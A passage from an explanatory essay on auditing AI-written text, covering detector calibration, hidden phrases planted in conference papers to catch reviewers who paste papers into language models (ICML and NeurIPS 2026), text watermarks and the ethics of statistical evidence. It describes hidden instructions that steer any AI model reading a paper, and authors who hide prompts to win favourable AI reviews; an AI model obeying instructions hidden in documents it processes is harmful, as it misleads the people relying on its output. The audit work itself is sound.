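is at most the target FDR, and accepts the texts above it as human.

The guarantee depends on that symmetry, which real rewriting models satisfy only approximately. With one of the three scores tested, only about 30% of the AI texts had a positive difference, so Liu had to re-centre the scores using texts from other subjects. After this correction, the same score had an observed FDR on GPT-3.5 texts of 17%, 18% and 20% for targets of 20%, 30% and 50%, and the method selected 83%, 85% and 87% of the human texts. With another score, the FDR was 22% at the 20% target, slightly too high.

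These error rates may be acceptable for filtering AI text out of a training set, but they would be far too high for an auditor who treated every leftover text as AI-written. In a collection of 9,000 human and 1,000 AI documents, selecting 83% of the human texts would leave about 1,500 human documents unselected, more than the total number of AI documents.

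## The case for planted signals: hidden phrases in papers under review

A calibrated detector's statistical guarantee holds only if new human documents resemble the old ones used to set its threshold. Conference organisers can avoid this condition because they supply the papers to reviewers. Before sending out a paper, they can draw a phrase at random and hide an instruction in the file for any AI model reading it to use the phrase in its review. A reviewer who works without AI doesn't know the phrase and can write it only by coincidence. The organisers can calculate the probability of that coincidence because they drew the phrase themselves.

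Supporters of planted signals argue that only this kind of evidence is good enough to use against a person. A reviewer who writes like ChatGPT, whether by chance or because reviewers in general have picked up its vocabulary, is no better than anyone else at guessing a phrase drawn at random from a hundred thousand. Randomised trials rely on the same principle, since a researcher doesn't have to understand everything that affects a patient's health if a coin toss decided who got the drug. The auditor also needs no calibration set.

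### The test for one review

Let W be the set of candidate phrases and |W| its size. The organisers draw one phrase, w*, uniformly at random from W, regardless of what the paper is about.

The obvious rule is to flag any review that contains w*, but this can go wrong. If a human review happened to contain every phrase in W, the rule would flag it whatever the draw. Rao and colleagues therefore also count how many different phrases from W appear in the review. They flag it only if w* is there and the count is at most k, a limit fixed in advance. The false-positive rate is then at most

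k / |W|.

To prove this, suppose that a human wrote the review, and let V be the set of phrases from W that appear in it. If V has more than k phrases, the test never flags the review. If V has k or fewer, the test flags the review only when w* is one of them. The reviewer wrote without knowing w*, so w* is still equally likely to be any phrase in W, and the probability that it is in V is |V|/|W|, which is at most k/|W|. This bound holds for every review the person could have written, so it also holds on average.

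The proof requires only a random draw that has no influence on what a human reviewer writes, so it holds regardless of which phrases people use or how often. If the instruction specifies a fixed place for the phrase, such as the opening words, a review can match only one phrase there, and the bound becomes 1/|W|.

Rao and colleagues tried three sets of phrases. One had 1,200 ways to open a review, made by combining five parts with 2, 5, 5, 4 and 6 options. Another had 1,000 technical terms, the least common of the 9,482 keywords that authors attached to ICLR 2024 papers. The largest had 109,989 invented citations, each pairing one of 9,999 surnames with a year from 2014 to 2024.

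The technical terms were a poor choice. They were rare as keywords, but 99.8% of human reviews from ICLR 2021 contained at least one of them, and the average review contained 4.6. A term drawn from the list of 1,000 should therefore match such a review about 0.46% of the time. With k = 10, which gives a bound of 1%, the measured false-positive rate was 0.45%, so the bound held even though almost every review contained terms from the list. But the test had less power. With k = 10 it missed 17% of the AI reviews that did contain their planted term, and with k = 1 it missed all of them, because the reviews also contained other terms from the list.

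### Pooling the allowance across reviews

A conference needs a limit on false flags across all its reviews, and here Bonferroni's correction fails completely. With 10,000 reviews, 109,989 phrases and a family-wise error rate (FWER) of 1%, it sets

k = 0.01 × 109,989 / 10,000 = 0.11.

Any review that contains its planted phrase contains at least one phrase from W. That count is above the cut-off of 0.11, so the test can never flag a review. Holm's procedure starts from the same cut-off, so it can't flag any either.

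An average allowance of 0.11 phrases per review is more than enough. The 10,022 human reviews from ICLR 2021 contained only about 320 of the invented citations in total, well below the allowance of about 1,100 for the whole collection. Bonferroni divides that allowance into 10,000 equal shares, each too small to use, even though most reviews need none of it.

Rao and colleagues instead apply the limit to the total. They count the phrases from W in each review, add up the counts, and require that

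total occurrences ≤ α|W|,

where α is the FWER they will accept. If this holds, they flag every review that contains its own planted phrase, with no further correction. The proof takes one step more than before. A human review with v phrases from W has a v/|W| chance of a false flag. The chance of at least one false flag is at most the sum of these chances, which is the total number of occurrences divided by |W|, and that is at most α.

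If the total is above the cap, the procedure discards reviews that contain many phrases, or phrases that appear in many reviews, until the total fits. It never flags a discarded review or one whose planted phrase was discarded. Discarding a phrase loses few detections when W is large, because each phrase has a 1 in |W| chance of being the one planted for a given review. The organisers must finish discarding before they look up which phrase belongs to which paper, because otherwise the discards could depend on the draw.

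About 120 of the ICLR 2021 reviews began with one of the 1,200 opening phrases, so flagging every match could have an FWER as high as 120/1,200, or 10%. To cap the FWER at 5%, the procedure must leave no more than 60 occurrences.

The cap also limits how many AI reviews an audit can catch. Every flagged review contains at least one phrase from W, so the number of flags can't exceed α|W|. At a FWER of 1%, the limit is 12 reviews with the opening phrases, 10 with the technical terms and 1,099 with the citations. A conference with thousands of AI reviews therefore needs a very large set of phrases, even if people rarely use them.

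Rao and colleagues tested the procedure by mixing 100 AI reviews, each containing its planted phrase, into the human reviews from ICLR 2021.

| Planted phrase | Size of W | Human reviews with a phrase from W | Power at FWER 5% | Power at FWER 1% | Power at FWER 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | 1,200 | 1.2% | 44% | 6% | not reported |
| Technical term | 1,000 | 99.8% | 4% | 0% | not reported |
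| Invented citation | 109,989 | 2.6% | not reported | 100% | 92% |

The procedure flagged no human review in any of these tests, or when the tests were repeated with 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. These results are reassuring about the software but add little to the proof, because a handful of clean runs is expected when an audit at a FWER of 1% should produce no false flags at least 99 times in 100.

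The power figures in the table apply only to AI reviews that contain their planted phrase, and models don't always follow the instruction to include it. The most reliable way of embedding the instruction was tested on 100 ICLR papers with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Depending on the model, the planted citation appeared in 95% to 100% of AI reviews, the opening words in 80% to 96%, and the technical term in 45% to 95%. On 52 grant proposals, GPT-4o included the citation 89% of the time. All of these models are now old.

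### ICML 2026

The largest audit of this kind took place at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers in 2026. The conference had banned reviewers from using language models in 2025, but in 2026 it had two policies. Policy A allowed no language models, except for inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

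Authors could require Policy A, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) stress in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers' account, that every reviewer under Policy A had either chosen it or said that both policies were fine. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that another 486 reviewers joined late and had to follow the no-AI policy.

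The organisers built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two for each paper. They used no general AI detector and flagged a review only if both phrases appeared. A person then read every flagged review to rule out innocent explanations, such as a reviewer noticing the instruction and commenting on it.

Under Policy A, the audit flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. The organisers deleted those reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers from the pool, along with all their reviews, because more than half of each one's reviews had been flagged. The heaviest penalty was for "reciprocal" reviewers, authors whom the conference required to review because they had submitted a paper. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the paper's reciprocal reviewer had broken the policy. These rejections also penalised any co-authors. ICML had warned in its notice of changes for 2026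 that it might reject all the papers of reviewers who failed in their duties. The organisers' account originally linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers. Eight days later, they corrected the number of reviewers to 398, because the other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.

The same update gave the FWER as 0.0001, a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A. It doesn't show the calculation, but the number is believable. A dictionary of 170,000 phrases has about 14.4 billion possible pairs. By the same argument as for single phrases, the FWER is at most the number of pairs that appear in each human review, added up over all reviews, divided by 14.4 billion. With about 53,000 reviews, a FWER of 0.0001 allows an average of 27 pairs per review. A review containing eight phrases from the dictionary has 28 pairs, so the stated FWER is consistent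 with reviewers using these phrases now and then.

Requiring both phrases greatly reduced the expected number of false flags. If the organisers had planted only one phrase per paper and the average human review contained eight phrases from the dictionary, they should have expected two or three false flags. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, the rate Pangram gives for its latest model, would produce about as many on 53,000 human reviews if that rate held for ICML reviews.

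The 0.0001 bound holds whatever share of the reviews used AI. If every reviewer had obeyed Policy A, the audit would almost certainly have flagged nothing. It produced 795 flags, and coincidence is not a serious explanation for any of them. The bound doesn't cover other ways a phrase could get into a human review, so the manual checks were still necessary.

### Why the count is a lower bound

The 795 reviews make up 1.5% of the reviews under Policy A. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless use, where a reviewer gives a model the paper and copies its answer into the review. It misses a reviewer who asks a model to explain a proof and then writes every sentence unaided. It can also miss someone who pastes in a whole AI review, because the model may have ignored the hidden instruction. Most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time in the organisers'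 tests before the submission deadline.

Kim and colleagues, who worked with the organisers, provide the best evidence on how much the audit missed. They surveyed reviewers anonymously in July 2026, after the review process had ended, and ran Pangram on a sample of reviews. Nihar Shah, who was ICML's scientific integrity chair, co-authored both the method and this study.

| | Policy A (no AI) | Policy B (limited AI) |
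|---|---|---|
| Reviews | about 53,000 | about 34,000 |
| Reviews flagged by planted phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Survey respondents who reported using AI | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as human-written | 48% | 35% |

The last row covers only reviewers who had accepted either policy and whom the study assigned to one at random.

Of the 732 survey respondents who said they were under Policy A, 165 (22.5%) admitted to using a language model. The survey excluded anyone the audit had caught, so these cases are in addition to the 506 flagged reviewers, who were about 4.5% of everyone under Policy A. If the respondents were typical of the reviewers who weren't caught, about 26% of Policy A reviewers used AI, and the audit caught roughly one in six of them. This estimate is rough because the survey reached a small fraction of reviewers and overrepresented those who had won an award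 for their reviews. Weighting for the award winners only changed the 22.5% to 23.3%, but people may also have been reluctant to admit to breaking a rule, even anonymously.

Pangram classed about half of the Policy A reviews as AI-generated or mixed, which suggests even more AI use. Some of those classifications may reflect the use of grammar checkers, which the policy tolerated, and some may be mistakes. But Pangram's error rate would have to be very high for the true figure to be near 1.5%.

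An auditor can't correct this count by dividing it by the test's power, as they could with an ordinary detector. Dividing 1.5% by 80% gives 1.9%, which is still far too low, because the 80% is the chance that a model follows the instruction when someone asks it for a review. The correction would need the chance that the test catches a reviewer who used AI in some way. Nobody has measured that chance, and it must vary a lot with how people use AI. A planted phrase is therefore very good at identifying some of the people who broke a rule, but nearly useless for estimating the AI share.

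### What a flag shows

A flag at ICML means that a model processed the paper and that some of its output ended up in the review. It does not show how much of the review the model wrote or whether the reviewer had read the paper. Agarwal and colleagues claim only that the reviewer used a language model at some stage, and they do not judge the quality of the review or the reviewer's intentions.

That was enough for Policy A, where any such use broke the rule, but it would not have been enough for Policy B. ICML took no action on the nearly 1,000 reviews (2.9%) flagged under Policy B, which let reviewers give the paper to a model and have it polish their text. A phrase could have slipped in that way. Some of these reviewers probably did have AI write their reviews, since 16% of survey respondents under Policy B admitted to having it draft an outline or parts of a review, which the policy prohibited.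 But the planted phrase can't be used to distinguish them from reviewers who followed the rules. This kind of evidence therefore works best with a complete ban and is much less useful when the rules allow some uses of AI but not others.

*AI's latest casualty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the 51 reviewers with more than half their reviews flagged had in effect let a chatbot do their thinking. That is a fair suspicion, but repeated flags show a habit of using AI output, not what the reviewer contributed. Someone who read every paper closely, made notes, and had a model turn the notes into prose, with the paper attached to the prompt, could be flagged just as often.

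There is also little evidence that the violations changed which papers were accepted. Kim and colleagues randomly moved some papers from Policy B to Policy A. Average scores were 3.31 under Policy A and 3.32 under Policy B, and acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. Many reviewers ignored their policy, which would shrink any difference, but the ban did reduce AI use. The main argument for the penalties is therefore that reviewers broke their agreement.

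### NeurIPS 2026 and the reviewers who blamed authors

NeurIPS used hidden instructions a few months later, with more complicated rules. The main-track handbook from NeurIPS (2026) allowed reviewers to use a language model only on specified papers, and only the model the conference provided. This exception was for an experiment in which NeurIPS (2026) planned to compare unassisted reviews with two kinds of AI-assisted ones. Giving a paper to any other chatbot broke the conference's confidentiality rule.

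The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that several reviewers found the instructions and objected publicly. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, called the method a trap that "presumes bad faith" and said it damages the relationship that peer review depends on. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey said that reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the most visible point of failure. The ICML survey partly supports her view, since many reviewers who admitted to questionable AI use attributed it to their workload. Shah, who disagrees with the critics, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for the ICML audit because they were tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot.

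Auer's own experience points to a more concrete harm. When he found the hidden text in the first of the eight papers he had to review, he assumed that the authors had put it there and recommended rejection. He reversed the recommendation after finding similar text in a second paper and reading about it online. His assumption was reasonable, because some authors do hide instructions in their papers to get favourable AI reviews. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that such prompts have made it into published papers. NeurIPS strictly prohibits authors from hiding them.

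The FWER limits the chance of wrongly accusing a reviewer. It doesn't cover this kind of mistake, which harms an author who did nothing wrong and may never learn why a score was low. The NeurIPS committee said it was telling reviewers who asked about the prompts not to penalise the papers. That doesn't help when a reviewer marks a paper down without asking, and nobody knows how often this happened. Organisers could prevent most of these cases by telling all reviewers in advance that the conference itself may plant text in the files, though this would also alert careless AI users.

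NeurIPS does not appear to have published an error rate or the number of reviewers it flagged. The committee told The Transmitter that it couldn't discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective.

### Phrases that people also write

The Transmitter reports that the phrases planted at NeurIPS included "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper". Many people could write either phrase without AI help, especially the second. Whether this matters depends on how the organisers chose the phrases.

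Common phrases matter little if the organisers drew a new pair for each paper from a large dictionary. A reviewer may well write "The claims of the paper", but is very unlikely to write it in a review of the one paper where it was planted, together with that paper's other phrase. Common phrases use up more of the allowance for total occurrences, and an organiser who follows Rao and colleagues' procedure would discard the most common ones. Like the technical terms, they reduce the test's power, but the bound on false flags still holds.

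If the organisers picked the phrases by hand and used them for every paper, the bound no longer holds, because it depends on a random draw. The false-positive rate is then the fraction of human reviews that contain both phrases. Suppose each phrase appears in 1% of human reviews. If the two are independent, about 5 out of 50,000 human reviews will contain both. If the same people tend to use both, the number could be as high as 500. The organisers could check old NeurIPS reviews to see how often the phrases occur together, but then they would be relying on past human writing again, which planted phrases were supposed to avoid.

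As an intermediate option, the organisers can draw one pair at random and use it for the whole conference. The proof still works, because adding up the chances of a false flag for each review doesn't require separate draws. But the FWER is then an average over the draws the organisers might have made, while the actual risk of false flags depends on the one they did make. If they happen to draw two common phrases, every reviewer who naturally uses them will be falsely flagged. A shared pair is also easily spoiled. Once a reviewer posts it online, others may read it before they write their reviews, and their wording is no longer independent of the draw. With a separate pair for each paper, a leak affects only that paper.

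The public evidence doesn't show which of these NeurIPS did. Atito says she saw the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own paper. If she means that the phrases were the same too, NeurIPS can't have drawn a new pair for each paper from anything like ICML's dictionary. But she may mean only that the instruction was worded the same way, in which case the phrases could have differed. Until NeurIPS explains how it chose the phrases, there is no reason to assume that ICML's error rate applies to NeurIPS reviews.

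### Planting facts instead of phrases

In *SemTrace*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a selection of true facts from the paper as the signal, which fits more naturally into a review than an arbitrary phrase. Their system finds 24 minor facts, arranges them in 12 pairs and chooses one from each pair. The hidden instruction tells the model to mention the 12 chosen facts without changing its opinion of the paper. Another model then checks which facts the review mentions. The score is the number of chosen facts mentioned minus the number of rejected facts mentioned, leaving out pairs where the evidence is unclear.

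Human reviewers mention facts from a paper too, so the system has to avoid facts they would mention anyway. It uses eight AI-generated reviews of the unmarked paper to estimate how often each fact appears. Eight reviews are too few to distinguish a fact that appears 1% of the time from one that appears 5%, and they show what AI models tend to mention rather than what human experts do.

A random choice of facts could still provide a guarantee. SemTrace always uses a code with six zeros and six ones, and there are 924 such codes. If the chosen facts depended only on a random draw among these codes, a human review would have at most a 1 in 924 chance of matching all 12. But to make the signal easier to read, SemTrace arranges the pairs and assigns zero and one within each pair after the code is chosen. The choice of facts is then no longer purely random, so the simple proof doesn't apply. Even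 a 1 in 924 chance would be too high for a large conference, since it allows up to 57 false flags among 53,000 human reviews. A longer code would help, if the paper contained enough suitable facts.

The ICML method may not stay effective for long either. Some respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey praised it but called it "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it. If they are right, future audits will catch fewer people. The false-positive bound would still hold, since it depends on how the phrases are drawn, not on what the models do.

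## Watermarks in a model's own output: tests and estimates of the share

A model's provider can watermark everything the model writes by using a secret key to steer its choice of words. A phrase hidden in a paper, by contrast, can catch a reviewer only if the reviewer gives that file to a model. People who write without the model don't know the key, so their words match the watermark's pattern only by chance. As with planted phrases, the auditor can calculate how often that happens without collecting any human texts.

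### Counting green words

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the best-known version, the green-list watermark, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before each word (strictly, each token), a program combines the key with the last few words and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The model then favours green words. If the green candidates had a combined probability of g, the watermark raises it to

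g e^δ / (g e^δ + 1 − g),

where δ sets the strength. With δ = 2, a 50% chance of a green word becomes 88%, but a 1% chance becomes only 7%. The watermark is therefore strong where many words would do and faint where the next word is almost forced. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, "Principia…", which has only one correct next word.

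An auditor with the key can recreate every split and count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a human text of 200 words should contain about 100. Suppose the auditor finds 130. Then

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2,

and the one-sided p-value is about 1 in 90,000. An auditor who flags every document with a score at least this high should expect about 11 false flags among a million human documents. (The z-score uses a normal approximation. The exact binomial probability is about 1 in 75,000, which gives 13 false flags.)

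A text needs only a few more green words to pass a much stricter cut-off. To keep the family-wise error rate at 5% over a million documents, Bonferroni's correction requires a p-value of at most 1 in 20 million. A 200-word text reaches that with 138 green words. A conformal p-value that small would require about 20 million calibration documents. Longer texts also give smaller p-values, so a 400-word text with the same 65% of green words has a z-score of 6 and a p-value of about 1 in a billion.

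### Repeated phrases

These p-values assume that the 200 colours are independent, like coin tosses. But *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains that the test scores each word together with the words just before it. The same combination always gets the same colour, so if a contract repeats a clause ten times, the test counts the same tosses ten times.

In an extreme case, a human text might contain 50 different combinations that each occur four times. It would reach 130 green words if at least 33 of the 50 combinations were green, which has a probability of about 1 in 60. A million such documents would produce about 16,000 false flags instead of 13. The auditor can avoid this by counting each combination once.

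*A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports more false positives than the z-test's theory predicts at all three cut-offs tested, and attributes the excess to the normal approximation. That approximation is fairly accurate for 200 words, so repetition may also contribute.

If the provider uses one key for everyone, a stock phrase has the same colours in every document that contains it, so a template that happens to be mostly green could get many of its users flagged together. A conference that plants the same pair of phrases in every paper faces the same risk.

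### The tournament in Gemini and Claude

Google and Anthropic use versions of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind scheme that replaces the two lists with a tournament. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes the method. With three keys, for example, the model draws eight candidates for the next word from its usual probabilities, so a likely word may fill several places. Each key gives every candidate a value of 0 or 1 that depends on the preceding words. The candidates compete in pairs, where a 1 beats a 0 and ties are settled at random. The first key's values decide the first round, the second key's decide the second, and the third key's decide the final. If one word fills all eight places, it is chosen regardless of the keys.

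The detector averages the values over the text, and the average should be about one half for human text and higher for watermarked text. SynthID-Text also skips the watermark when the same preceding words come up again in a response. This removes some of the repetition from AI text but none from human text.

### Text that mixes human and watermarked words

Many documents contain both human and AI sentences, and an auditor may want to know the proportion. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, start from what they call a pivotal statistic. This is a number computed from a word and the key whose distribution on human text is known exactly, whatever the person wrote. The colour of a word is one example. If α is now the proportion of words with an intact watermark, each statistic follows the mixture

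(1 − α) × human distribution + α × watermarked distribution.

Mixture models of word use have the same form, but they need reference texts for both the human and the AI parts. With a watermark, the human part is known by construction, but the watermarked part is still unknown because it depends on how many good options the model had at each word.

With a green list, this makes α impossible to determine. Let μ be the fraction of watermarked words that are green. The green fraction of the whole text is then 0.5 + α(μ − 0.5). If 65% of the words are green, the model may have written all of them with μ = 65%, half of them with μ = 80%, or 30% of them with μ = 100%. All three cases produce exactly the same data, so a longer text doesn't help. The auditor can say only that α is at least 30%, since μ can't exceed 100%. (The lower bound from excess words works the same way.)

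Li and colleagues also show what happens if an auditor adds a tiny penalty to the maximum-likelihood calculation to force a single answer. When 30% of human words and 90% of watermarked words are green, and the true watermarked share is 50%, their formula gives an estimate of 62%, however much text there is.

The share of watermarked text can be determined if the statistic is continuous. In the Gumbel-max watermark, which Scott Aaronson proposed, the key gives each candidate word a random number U between 0 and 1. The model picks the word with the largest value of U^(1/P), where P is the word's probability. The pivotal statistic is the U of the chosen word. In human text it is uniformly distributed, so 10% of words have a value below 0.1 and 1% have one below 0.01. In watermarked text, low values are rare because the model tends to pick words with high values of U. If the model always chooses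 between two equally likely words, only 1% of its words have a value below 0.1, and only 0.01% have one below 0.01.

Almost all the very low values must therefore come from human words. The simplest estimator compares their frequency with the frequency expected in a fully human text:

α ≈ 1 − (observed fraction below the cut-off) / (cut-off).

If the true proportion is 50%, then 5.5% of words fall below a cut-off of 0.1, and the estimate is 45%. With a cut-off of 0.01, the share is 0.505% and the estimate is 49.5%. The lower cut-off removes nearly all the bias but leaves far fewer words below it. In a 1,000-word text, only about five words would fall below 0.01, and the standard error would be about 22 percentage points, compared with 7 with a cut-off of 0.1.

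This argument requires the model to have had some choice at every word. If a word had a probability of 100%, its value is uniformly distributed even when the model wrote it, so the word looks human-written. Words that were almost certain are nearly as much of a problem in practice. Li and colleagues' better estimators therefore measure how often low values occur in watermarked text from a comparable open model and correct for that rate, much as an auditor corrects a count of flagged documents for a detector's power. Their best estimator uses the whole distribution of values and gives the most weight to the most informative ones.

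In simulations with a million words, the estimator's average error was between 0.09 and 0.16 percentage points. Li and colleagues then had three open models write 500-token continuations of 500 documents, with the Gumbel-max watermark switched on at random for a set proportion of tokens. The average error was between 0.4 and 1.7 points at the models' normal randomness setting, and between 2.6 and 7.5 points at a lower setting that made their word choices more predictable. Estimating the share by labelling each word as watermarked or not and averaging the labels gave errors of 8 to 28 points.

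The errors are small because the amount of text is large. Error usually falls with the square root of the word count, so an error of 0.11 points on a million words corresponds to about 5 points on a 500-word essay. The estimate also counts only words whose signal is intact, which are fewer than the words the model wrote. Each word's statistic depends on the words before it, so when a person changes one word, the next few also lose their signal.

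Li and colleagues did not analyse SynthID-Text. Its average score is ambiguous in the same way as a green count, because a few strongly marked words and many weakly marked ones can give the same average. But each word has several values, and their joint pattern may allow a better estimate.

### From single texts to a collection

An auditor who only wants to estimate the AI share can count the flagged documents and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction. With a watermark, the false-positive rate is known, which removes most of the uncertainty in the estimate when the AI share is low.

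Detection power still has to be measured by testing. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, was detectable in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics. A large audit would need a stricter cut-off. If the scores of human and watermarked passages were normally distributed with the same spread, raising the cut-off to a z-score of 4.2, as in the green-list example, would reduce the detection rate for psychology passages from 80% to about 14% at 200 tokens and from 95% to about 39% at 400 tokens. A watermark therefore makes it easy to limit false flags on short texts, but the auditor may detect few of the watermarked ones.

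*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) proposes a watermark that can estimate the share of texts a model wrote but is too weak to identify anyone. The key colours whole responses green or red, instead of individual words. The model drafts a response and returns it if it is green. If it is red, the model returns it 37% of the time and otherwise drafts another. When half of all possible responses are green, 73% of watermarked responses are green, compared with 50% of human texts.

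A green text therefore multiplies the odds of AI use by only about 1.5, which is no basis for accusing its author. Over a collection, however, the share is

(green fraction − 50%) / 23%.

If 52.3% of 10,000 texts are green, the estimated share is 10%, with a standard error of about 2 points. In Han and Hashimoto's tests at this setting, the typical error on web text was about 4 points. With a stronger signal but only 100 essays, it was about 11 points. The method requires the provider to generate about one and a half drafts per response. It would suit those who think audits should measure populations without accusing anyone, because it builds that restriction into the signal.

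### Who watermarks text, and who can check

Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content in a way that machines can detect. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that about 190 organisations have signed the accompanying voluntary code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Three of them have described text watermarks in their main products.

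| Provider | Text with a watermark | Who can run the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | No public detector for text |
| Anthropic | 19 Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations and selected enterprises |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, from October 2026; elsewhere only for API customers who switch it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

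The list of Claude models is in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, which warns that six of the older ones may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the sampling settings. Eligible organisations include regulators, news media, independent researchers and educational organisations, so a university could apply. Google opened its SynthID detector to everyone in October, but *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) lists only photos, video and audio as files it checks. Rijo reports that OpenAI keeps its text detector off the public web because it could miss watermarks or produce false positives.

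These gaps make a watermark count a lower bound on the AI share. An American university would find no watermark in an essay that a student wrote with ordinary ChatGPT. Anthropic's key detects only Claude's text, so an auditor needs a separate test for each provider. Three tests, each with a 1% false-positive rate, give a human document about a 3% chance of at least one false flag. Documents from before August 2026 will rarely contain any watermark except Gemini's. If the corrected count is 10% and watermarked products produced a third of the AI text in the collection, the AI share is 30%, but the auditor cannot learn from the watermarks what fraction of the AI text came from those products.

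The count is a lower bound on AI use only if the definition is broad enough to include heavy editing and translation. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, and that a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word. Proofreading usually changes too few words to leave a detectable signal.

Even an organisation with access to a detector has to trust the provider's calibration. Nemecek and colleagues found in September that no provider had published how its deployed detector was calibrated. Theory gives the false-positive rate of a correctly built test, and an auditor could check the detector's actual rate with a negative control. But if the detector returns only yes or no, the auditor cannot choose a stricter threshold for a larger collection.

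Outsiders without the key have tried to detect watermarks by experiment. Desyatirikov asked Claude models to copy or write out a number and then pick a random word from a list of four, to see whether the digits consistently shifted the choice. A published version of this test found nothing in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. A redesigned version found a large shift, but the planned verdict was inconclusive because the model refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some numbers than for others. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar shift only after Anthropic added a watermark to it, which is fairly good evidence that the test detected the watermark. But such experiments take thousands of requests to establish whether a model has a watermark, and they can't show whether a particular document contains one.

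## The case that a score cannot convict one person

Detectors, planted phrases and watermarks all have error rates, which are averages over many documents, but a person facing a penalty has to answer for only one. For this reason, some hold that no score is sufficient evidence against an individual. They argue that a true statement about a group, or about how often a test is wrong, is not yet evidence of what a particular author did. If they are right, making detectors more accurate won't solve the problem.

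Philosophers and legal scholars were arguing about this decades before ChatGPT, mostly with the help of invented court cases.

### The gatecrasher

The best-known example comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and nobody can testify about who climbed over the fence. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. In a civil case they need only show that their claim is more likely true than not, and the probability that this spectator didn't pay is 0.501. Yet it seems plainly unjust for the spectator to lose. Cohen adds that the organisers could win against every other spectator in the same way, and so collect 1,000 admission fees when 499 people had already paid.

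The problem remains even when the percentage is higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes a criminal version by Charles Nesson, in which 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard and nothing shows which one took no part. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, but convicting him on that basis still seems wrong.

The estimate that 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI help in December 2025 is the same kind of number. If a journal banned all AI help and penalised one author because of that figure, it would have an equally good case against every other author that month, including the 11% who obeyed the ban, without reading a single paper. So the 89% can't justify a penalty. Few people would dispute this, but they disagree about why, and the reason determines whether a detector score, which does depend on the text, fails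 too.

### Three explanations

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) argues that statistical evidence lacks a causal connection to the fact it is used to prove. In her main example, a weaving taxi causes an accident, and the victim knows only that six in ten of the taxis out that night belonged to Red Cab. That proportion neither helped cause the accident nor resulted from it. Testimony that the taxi looked red would be different, even from an unreliable witness, because the taxi's being red would explain why it looked red. Thomson calls this individualized evidence. Without it, she suggests, a correct verdict is just luck, like correctly predicting that someone with five of the 100 tickets in a lottery will lose.

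The 89% fails this test, but a detector score could pass it, because a model having written the essay would explain why its wording is so typical of AI. Thomson doesn't object to numbers as such, and she counts a racially lopsided workforce as individualized evidence that an employer discriminated against one applicant. But she notes that the victim's testimony is individualized evidence only that a taxi caused the accident, not that a red one did, since taxis of both colours look like taxis. A detector that responds to smooth, formulaic prose may have the same weakness, since its score shows that the essay is formulaic, and some people write that way without AI.

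Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, call a finding sensitive if the court would probably not have made it had the accused been innocent. If A had paid, the proportion of gatecrashers would have been almost the same, so a verdict based on it is insensitive. They compare two lawsuits over a bus accident. In one, a witness who is right 70% of the time identifies a Blue Bus. In the other, the only evidence is that Blue Bus owns 70% of the buses. The probabilities are equal, but if another company's bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably have said something else, while Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses.

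A detector's 1% false-positive rate is an average over authors, so it doesn't show that a flag is sensitive for a particular author. If someone's unaided prose nearly always gets a high score, the detector would have flagged their essay with or without AI. The flag is then as insensitive as the rodeo statistic, even if the published error rate is exactly right. This is the best argument against convicting on a score, because testing more texts by other people cannot rebut it, though running the detector on the author's own earlier essays might.

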